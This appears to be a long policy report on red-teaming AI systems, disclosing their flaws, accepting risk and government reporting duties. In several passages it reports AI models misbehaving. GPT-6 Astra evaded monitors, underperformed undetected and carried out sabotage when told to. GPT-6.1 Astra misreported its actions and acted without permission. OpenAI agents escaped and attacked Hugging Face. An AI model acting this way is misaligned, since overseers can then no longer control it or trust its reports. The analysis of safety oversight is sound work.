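OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent's vulnerability to CAISI's attack within one business day. The attack needed several flaws to work together, two of them ordinary software bugs, so fixing one of them may have been enough to stop it. But CAISI found the flaws after the product's release, so users were exposed until the fix.

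Sixteen researchers with doctorates relevant to biological safety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. VentureBeat reported that these findings led to fixes before launch. CAISI's later success is a good reason not to treat even a productive round of testing as complete.

From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI strengthened them, and the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect misuse.

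By the end of testing, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and would trigger many warnings while looking for one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, so a real attacker would probably lose the account before finishing. This is a good result for OpenAI, but the protection depends on someone acting on the warnings and on attackers not opening new accounts.

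Anthropic describes its fixes in useful detail but doesn't say how long they took. Without the dates when each flaw was reported, fixed and retested, outsiders can't tell whether users were exposed for a day or for months. Developers should publish these dates once a flaw is safe to discuss.

### One Astra released, another held back

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a weakness it had found in testing. The model was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

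OpenAI added monitoring wherever outside customers use Astra with tools, which requires significant computing power. OpenAI argued that the worrying results came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety limits less often than its predecessor in other tests. The argument has some force, but more monitoring is an imperfect safeguard against a model that can evade it. If a model can underperform undetected, its good results on other tests are also weaker evidence.

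Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The model sometimes misreported its actions, acted without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

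The model had also become better at finishing tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

Both models were worse than their predecessors in some respect, but OpenAI accepted the flaw only in GPT-6 Astra, possibly because it appeared mainly when testers asked for it, while GPT-6.1 went beyond its permissions without being told to. Holding back GPT-6.1 looks right, because a retailer can't safely use an agent that cancels an order without permission and then says it didn't. The news reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell what rate OpenAI would accept.

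### What a risk acceptance contains

In the earlier example, a manager signed a note accepting the remaining risk and the retailer launched with a 0.2% leak rate. A note that does no more than that is nearly useless. A better one would read:

> In about 0.2% of attempts, the agent gives a stranger another customer's address (finding 14, build of 24 February). Limiting the agent to the logged-in customer's records will remove the flaw but take until 30 April. Turning off address lookup until then would send 400 customers a day to the telephone line. Meanwhile, the agent will answer one question a day about any customer who has not logged in, and security staff will check every address it gives out. As the executive responsible for the database, I accept the remaining risk until 30 April. This acceptance ends at once if a real address leaks or the model changes. The head of security, the customer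 service managers and the developer have read this acceptance.

Much of the protection comes from the limit on questions. At one attempt a day, someone looking for a particular woman has about an 11% chance of getting her address within 60 days. At ten a day, the chance is 70%. An executive who sees these figures may, and probably should, decide that turning off address lookup is worth 400 telephone calls.

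The reason for not fixing a flaw should be specific enough for someone to challenge. Gekker and colleagues observe that cost, integration and lack of organisational capacity can delay fixes even when they exist. The record should therefore state the price of any fix rejected as too expensive, and name the person who judged a fix too difficult.

The owner must have the authority to pay for the fix and take the agent offline. The expiry date forces that person to decide again. Without one, a temporary exception can last for years. If the rebuild is late, the owner should have to sign a new acceptance with current test results or switch off the feature. A developer's acceptance should also list the deployers the developer has told about the flaw, since they may be able to limit the harm.

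OpenAI's public overview of GPT-6 Astra states the flaw and the extra safeguard, and says the company is still investigating. It doesn't name an owner or set a date for a new decision. An internal document may include both, but customers could judge the risk better if the public version did too.

### Who can block a release

OpenAI has changed who can hold back a release. Under its December 2023 plan, an advisory group would review safety reports, leadership would decide on releases and the board would hold a veto, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI later gave an independent board committee the power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

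OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. The advisory group "may" review these decisions and the board committee may oversee them, so it is unclear which decisions must go to either body.

The standard matters as much as the person applying it. Fortune (2025) described criticism of a clause that let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause keeps a careful company from losing its market to a careless rival, but it also lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the commitments in 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. More simply,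 a retailer can ask its developer who can stop a release and who can overrule that person.

The head of a product knows what a delay would cost the company but usually gains from an early launch. A safety team with an absolute veto has the opposite incentive, because it loses little by being too cautious. A sensible compromise is to let the safety lead block a release and let only someone more senior, who is not responsible for the launch date, overrule the block. Whoever overrules it would have to sign the risk acceptance. At the retailer, the head of security could block the agent's release and the chief executive could overrule the block. The head of customer service would then no longer have to judge a test of their own product.

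This arrangement is weaker when the people at risk are outside the company, because everyone who can block the release works for the company that profits from it. Outside assessors can help. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and internal systems, with public reports to follow. As the article describes them, the agreements do not let the assessors stop a release, but a critical public report would make a bad decision harder to defend.

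Governments can act without a company's consent, but they don't always act consistently. Forkast points out that GPT-5.6 was released broadly even though UK AISI's findings suggested its jailbreaks might be more serious than those that led the US government to disable Fable 5. Without a published severity scale, a developer can't know in advance which flaws will stop a release, and the public can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

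## Disclosure: who is told about a flaw, and when

The retailer's risk acceptance went to its head of security, its customer service managers and the developer. The flaw also matters to other companies that use the same model, developers whose models share the weakness, and the customers whose addresses could leak. They can protect themselves only if someone tells them, but anyone who receives the full record could misuse it or pass it on.

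### What each audience needs

The *developer* comes first and needs the contractor's whole record.

*Deployers* need less detail. Another shop using the same model needs to know that a polite stranger can get the model to hand over someone else's record, which versions do this, how often it happened in the test, and what to do today, such as limiting lookups to the logged-in customer. It doesn't need the story about the wife's parcel. A developer should send this notice before it has a fix, since deployers can often reduce the harm themselves. This is a sound professional norm, whether or not the law requires it.

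Ordinary software has a similar problem. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a supplier has a fix ready but the companies that build on its product haven't yet passed it on to users. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announced each report within about a week. It named the supplier, product, report date and publication deadline, but gave no technical details. Companies downstream then know to ask their supplier about a fix.

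*Other developers* need the attack, or at least the technique, because they can't test for an attack they don't know about. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that model developers tell each other about significant risks and their remedies.

*Affected users* need advice they can act on. A woman hiding from a former partner, for example, needs to know that the chat agent has access to her address and how to have that access removed. A failure rate is of little use to her. The *public*, including researchers and future customers, mainly needs to know how serious the flaw was, how long the fix took and how much risk remains, in order to judge the companies.

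The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information from biological safety tests into three tiers. High-level methods and findings go to the public. Detailed methods and threat models go to trusted networks, which can include governments and other developers. Specific model vulnerabilities go only to those who need them to make a decision, such as the developer, the deployer, the evaluator or national security bodies. So by default, a rival developer might learn that some model has a weakness, but not which model or how the attack works. This restriction seems too strict when the rival's model may have the same weakness.

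### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the software's maker a fixed time to repair it, customarily 90 days, and then publishes. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until last month, if the maker fixed a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. If the maker missed the deadline, Project Zero usually published on day 90. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, cites earlier research showing that outside disclosure greatly speeds up companies' fixes.

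Google Project Zero is shortening its disclosure deadline, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The new policy drops the extra 30 days and cuts the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero argues that language models help attackers find the same flaw while it is still secret, and let them turn a published fix into a working attack almost at once.

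Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets similar limits for flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. From January 2027, vendors will get 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix its reports ahead of more severe ones, or stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Some of those reports were probably too recent to have been fixed, but the backlog supports Hutchins's concern.

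The evidence that attackers have sped up is also weaker than the new policies suggest. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) finds no noticeable drop in the time from disclosure to attack. Fixes haven't sped up much either. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, gives vendors 120 days to fix them, and in a sample of 1,417 of its advisories the median fix took between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. Medians so close to the limit suggest that many vendors work to the deadline, so a shorter one might well speed them up. But even Chrome, whose median for outside reports was 36 to 45 days in 2026, would miss a 30-day deadline more than half the time.

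### Why AI flaws fit the model unevenly

People who set disclosure deadlines for software assume that the vendor can finish the repair. But the retailer's agent still leaks occasionally after retraining, so the developer may call the flaw fixed while the contractor disagrees. Project Zero had so many disputes of this kind over ordinary software that a fix no longer affects its publication date. It will still track whether vendors have fixed each flaw and say so when they haven't. This approach suits AI flaws well because the contractor can publish on the agreed date and state the remaining failure rate without settling what "fixed" means.

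One attack may also work on many models. As *FLARE-AI* points out, several developers must then coordinate, and software security already has a formal protocol for this, called Vultron. If everyone waits for the slowest developer, users of the other models stay exposed to an attack that nobody has told them about, but if the fastest developer publishes first, attackers learn what to try on the rest. When many software projects share a flaw, Anthropic aims to notify all of them before publishing it.

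A report on an AI flaw may itself contain instructions for causing harm, and this is the hardest difference from software flaws to handle. A report on a software flaw loses most of its danger once users install the fix. A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a pathogen may work again after a fix if someone slightly rewords it, and the instructions stay dangerous even if the model no longer produces them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing such vulnerabilities more widely only after a fix or a preset time, for example 12 months.

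Anthropic's software policy seems to do the opposite, since it publishes severe flaws sooner than minor ones. The difference makes sense because a company that knows its software is flawed can install a fix or switch the program off. Hardly anyone outside the developer can defend against a biological jailbreak, so publishing the details mostly helps attackers. The retailer's leak falls in between, because other shops can protect themselves but need time.

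AI flaws are easier to handle in one respect when the developer hosts the model, because it can update the safeguards for every customer at once and attackers get no downloadable fix to study. Open-weight models don't have this advantage.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

An outside researcher who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists and traced changes in the policies up to August 2025.

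They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), not even a contact address. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying, and 8% gave only a contact. Just 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks at all. Policies that named a particular kind of flaw treated it very differently depending on the kind:

| Flaw | Policies that name it | Policies that accept reports of it |
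|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucination (stating invented things as fact) | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The percentages cover only the few policies that name each flaw. The ten companies that explicitly accept prompt injection reports make up about 4% of the whole sample. Others may accept them in practice. The coding company Cursor, for example, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI flaws.

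Based on the table, the contractor should first describe the address leak as unauthorised access to another customer's data, because every policy that mentions this problem would accept the report. Calling the leak a jailbreak would also be accurate, but most policies that mention jailbreaks would exclude it.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- *Proactive* vendors (46, or 17%) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and give detailed guidance. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their ordinary policy, and eight send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. OpenAI was one of those eight, but has since opened its paid safety bounty.
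- *Silent* vendors (115, or 44%) have a reporting channel but don't say whether it covers AI flaws.
- *Restrictive* vendors (103, or 39%) are the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. Tripadvisor, for instance, rules out attacks on its AI systems.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding flaws. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five objected that testers couldn't reproduce the failure consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch it. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

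Google's argument holds when a user gets a chatbot to write a rude poem, but not when the session gives access to other people's records or the output helps the user hurt someone else. The objection about reproducibility is also weak, since a vendor can ask for a failure rate instead of requiring the failure to occur every time. A vendor that can't patch a flaw may have a reason not to pay for the report, but it should still want to read it, because deployers may be able to work around the flaw.

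Even a vendor that accepts a report may not be able to act on it, because many AI applications run on another company's model. The researcher may not know which model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports to the model's developer or name the models they use and link to the right policy. Their sample excluded companies that only install a chatbot on their website, so it would not have included the retailer. The retailer can still follow the advice by publishing one contact address and promising to forward reports about the model.

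A report sent to the right contact may still get no response. Piao and colleagues describe how researchers told several companies that hidden changes in text encoding could fool their commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies made no fix at the time.

### The terms between testers and developers

Testers whom a developer hires or invites usually sign a confidentiality agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among leading developers, lists independent judgement, confidentiality agreements and access to only the minimum necessary information among the key elements of an effective assessment. It does not list a right to publish. A tester who concludes that a model is unsafe could therefore be barred from saying so publicly.

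Some secrecy is fair because developers have trade secrets and testers have confidential material of their own, such as test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect testers' information particularly poorly. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train its next model on them, and the tester then has to write new ones.

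Independent researchers face limits as well. In its bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. When Anthropic's own models find flaws in other companies' software, it plans to give those companies 30 or 45 days. It would be fairer for Anthropic to accept a similar limit for reports about its own systems, with an exception for dangerous instructions.

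A developer has good reason to read a tester's report before publication, because a tester may not realise that a detail gives away a trade secret or helps an attacker. The danger is that the review becomes a veto. A contract could prevent this with a clause such as:

The developer has 14 days to review the draft and may ask the tester to remove trade secrets, personal data or instructions for an attack, but may not change any result or conclusion. If the two disagree about a removal, the reviewer named in Annex B decides within seven days. The tester may publish on the agreed date, with the developer's reply attached, and may state publicly that it disagrees with the developer's account of the test.

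The last right matters because developers often summarise outside tests in their own documents. Without it, a tester who found the safeguards weak may have to stay silent while the developer quotes only the tester's more favourable results.

Payment creates a conflict of interest. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer, and a bounty hunter has a reason to exaggerate flaws. Refusing all payment would leave the work to people who can afford to do it for free. A better arrangement is a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the results or on the developer's approval of the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer. That disclosure should include free model credits, such as those METR received.

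The companies that take part in a test may also want secrecy. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they could find flaws in their software. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, these partners originally asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that they could share important findings. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this change because the programme excluded most financial supervisors.

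### What developers and evaluators publish

The system card is a developer's main public account of its tests. Recent cards include some unflattering results, such as the UK institute's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Still, the developer chooses what to include, and a card describes a model around the time of its release.

Anthropic has added a second kind of document, a Risk Report that it expects to publish every three to six months. The August 2026 edition revealed a serious lapse in its safeguards. Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A system card, which covers a model about to be released, could easily miss a lapse in how the company runs its models.

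Outside evaluators' reports can add what a developer leaves out, though the developer may limit what they cover, as OpenAI did with METR's inquiry.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a common standard for such reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist includes the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and scored the test, the model version and safeguards they used, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the results and human performance on the same task.

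The questions about interpretation are the most demanding. Developers should state what evidence would have proved their conclusion wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement.

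STREAM grades the report of a test, not the test itself, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully. The first version doesn't cover red teaming, but most of its questions apply to red teaming too.

Promises alone have produced patchy disclosure. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, share information about risks and encourage outsiders to report flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

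Of the 16 companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered every risk listed in the promise, from biological weapons and hacking to harm to society. The companies scored an average of 34.4% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and eight scored zero. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies.

A zero means Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Some of them probably did more testing than their scores reflect. The study is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about red teaming, and its data are now two years old. But a customer choosing a model can't rely on tests that nobody outside the company can see.

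### How much should everyone else learn?

The case for *full publication* is that it puts pressure on developers, lets other researchers check the result and helps users protect themselves. Secrecy may also gain little time if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. Companies that control the evidence can be tempted to hide it. As a warning, McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

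The Vioxx case is a good argument for publishing the risk, but it doesn't justify publishing an attack. Patients needed to know that the drug could harm their hearts, and nobody could have used that fact to poison them. But a novice may be able to copy a working jailbreak in seconds, even if an expert took hours to find it.

Under *selective disclosure*, testers publish the existence, seriousness and frequency of a flaw but withhold the method. ISED recommends openness by default, with exceptions for attack techniques and dangerous test data, which evaluators can send securely to developers and government institutes. The main objection is that a company can call information dangerous when it is only embarrassing. Letting an independent body see the withheld part can reduce this problem, provided the company doesn't choose a body that favors it.

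*Notice to deployers only* gives deployers time to act before attackers hear about the flaw. This is sensible for a few weeks but doesn't work well for longer. If a developer notifies 1,000 deployers and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the notice, the chance of at least one leak is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). The people at risk are not told about the flaw, and the developer faces no public deadline.

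For most flaws, it is best to notify deployers first and then disclose selectively on a fixed date. The notice should leave out the attack's wording to limit the damage from a leak. In the public report, the tester should say what they withheld, why, and who has checked it.

### A timetable for one flaw

Suppose the contractor confirms the address leak on 12 February, which becomes day 0. The dates below adapt the software deadlines to a flaw that the developer can reduce but only deployers can remove:

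| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (12 February) | Contractor | Sends the full record to the retailer and the developer over a secure channel, with the planned publication date |
| 2 | Developer | Names a person in charge and starts reproducing the leak |
| 7 | Developer | Tells every deployer whose product gives the model access to personal records: the effect, the versions, the measured rate and temporary protections, but not the attack |
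| 14 | Developer | Sends the technique privately to other developers whose models may have the same weakness |
| 15 | Contractor | Takes the report to an outside coordinator if the developer has not answered |
| 17 (1 March) | Retailer | If it launches, tells customers what the agent can see and lets them remove their address from its reach |
| 30 (14 March) | Developer and contractor | The fix window closes; the contractor retests, and the developer sends deployers the remaining leak rate |
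| 44 | Developer | Last date for a fix if the contractor has granted a 14-day extension |
| 77 (30 April) | Retailer | Finishes limiting the agent to the logged-in customer's records |
| 90 (13 May) | Contractor | Publishes the effect, the rates before and after the fix, the dates of each step and any disagreement |
| 365 | Contractor and developer | Publish the attack's wording, or explain publicly why it is still too dangerous |

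In this example, the developer delivers the retrained build on day 12, well inside its window, but the agent still leaks in 0.2% of attempts. Publication is set for day 90 because other deployers may need the same two-month rebuild as the retailer. If they could protect themselves in an afternoon, publishing on day 45 would be better. A developer that misses its window has to tell deployers so on day 30, and the publication date stays the same.

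If someone uses the flaw to attack real customers, this schedule no longer applies. The retailer should immediately switch off address lookup and tell the people affected, and the developer should alert all deployers the same day. The contractor can bring the public warning forward to seven days after the attack is discovered, which is the limit Anthropic uses for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Reports to the authorities have separate deadlines.

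The retailer should get the contractor and the developer to agree to these dates before the test begins, because once the contractor has found a flaw, at least one of them will have a reason to want more time.

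## What must be reported to governments, and when

The timetable for the address leak involves the developer, other deployers and the customers, but no government office. The law doesn't require most flaws to be reported to a government. Governments learn about flaws mainly by testing models before release, when developers let them, and from reports that a few laws require, which are nearly always due only after something has gone wrong.

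### Testing by the US government

CAISI, the US government centre that found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, has agreements with five developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

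The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST lists nothing that a developer must always hand over. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests they sometimes don't.

The results help developers make what NIST calls voluntary improvements. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's announcement neither authorizes CAISI to order a fix nor commits it to publishing its findings, so customers may never hear of a flaw that the government knows about.

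The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, directed several agencies to design a second route, a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive early access.

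The order provides for confidentiality and protection of the developer's intellectual property. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them. The test measures only hacking ability, so being able to help someone grow a pathogen would not make a model qualify.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers.

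### A licence in all but name?

The order says that it authorises no mandatory licensing. According to an essay in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed a licence without a statute. But ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls 19 days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. No statute requires this reporting, and the agreement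 doesn't bind Anthropic's rivals.

In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. It launched the model widely only after the administration approved, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Both that piece and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, conclude that the voluntary programme is in practice a licensing regime.

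A developer that has watched a rival lose its main product in an evening is unlikely to treat a government request as optional. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president's discretion. A proper licensing law would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal.

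One easy improvement would be to publish the threshold that triggers review while keeping the tests themselves classified, as De Mooy suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Encryption export rules worked this way for decades, with a public limit on key length. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

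### The request to test before the UK

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

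The request concerns which government tests a model first. It doesn't oblige a developer to give either government anything, and the UK institute has only ever had access by agreement. An unnamed US official described the request as the policy for every new frontier model. The UK institute did test GPT-6 Astra before release, so either US agencies had tested it first or the policy had exceptions. Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 at all.

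Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to three models that the companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. The UK institute can test a public model as any customer can, but by then it has lost the chance to have flaws fixed before launch. Its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 showed the value of that chance. If the US review takes all the time before a release, developers will lose a second team that has been very good at finding flaws.

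### What the EU requires

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially and document the tests. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

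In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, delaying other duties but leaving these in place. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the Commission's AI regulator, the AI Office, can now run its own evaluations, order remedies and impose fines.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting an incident. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies may sign as a way of showing that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory must send its first report within:

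- two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The first deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI realised on 19 July that its model had attacked Hugging Face, so a five-day limit would have expired on 24 July, although its agents had first escaped in May. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time to report. Signatories partly make up for this by promising to keep relevant records before any incident occurs.

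The Code also requires the developer to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, whether or not any harm has occurred. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. The report includes all test results relevant to serious risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the limitations of the safeguards, and a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit most of this up to 15 business days late.

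When something later undermines the argument, the developer must update the report within a reasonable time and share the update within five business days of approving it. A near miss can be enough to require an update. This is close to a duty to report known flaws, but the developer decides whether a new flaw is serious enough to undermine its argument.

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose whom to hire. Their providers must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days, or within ten days for a death and two for the most serious disruptions. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only this article. Developers reporting under Article 55 therefore have to rely mainly on the Code.

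The July amendment delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is outside that chapter, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those delayed, and until they apply it is hard to see whom Article 73 binds.

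Article 20, which is also delayed, goes further than Article 73. Once it applies, a provider must tell the authorities if it learns that a high-risk system on the market endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if nobody has been hurt. The retailer's chat agent isn't high-risk, so neither article covers it.

### California, New York and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

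Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Either someone must have died or been injured because an outsider stole or tampered with the model or the developer lost control of it, or a catastrophic risk must have come true. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less damage than that.

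A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, when the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors when testers told it to, so that result seems to be exempt. If a model did the same during an ordinary coding test, its developer might have to report it.

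The exception is reasonable, because otherwise every successful test for deception could trigger a report and developers would have a reason to run fewer of them. But it also exempts much of the best pre-release evidence from reporting, since a model that can evade monitoring on request is more dangerous than one that can't, whoever made the request.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A serious flaw could appear in either summary, though probably in general terms.

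New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments this year, its definition of an incident closely follows California's, but large developers will have only 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The broader definition that legislators passed in 2025 included critical failures of a developer's controls that gave clear evidence of a greater risk of severe harm, so it might have covered a safeguard failure that had harmed nobody.

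The federal government wants to override such laws. An executive order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department and other agencies to act against them (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). It also calls for a federal statute to replace them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft bill published in June would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws. Unless Congress or a court acts, developers should plan to comply with both states' rules.

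### Product security and personal data

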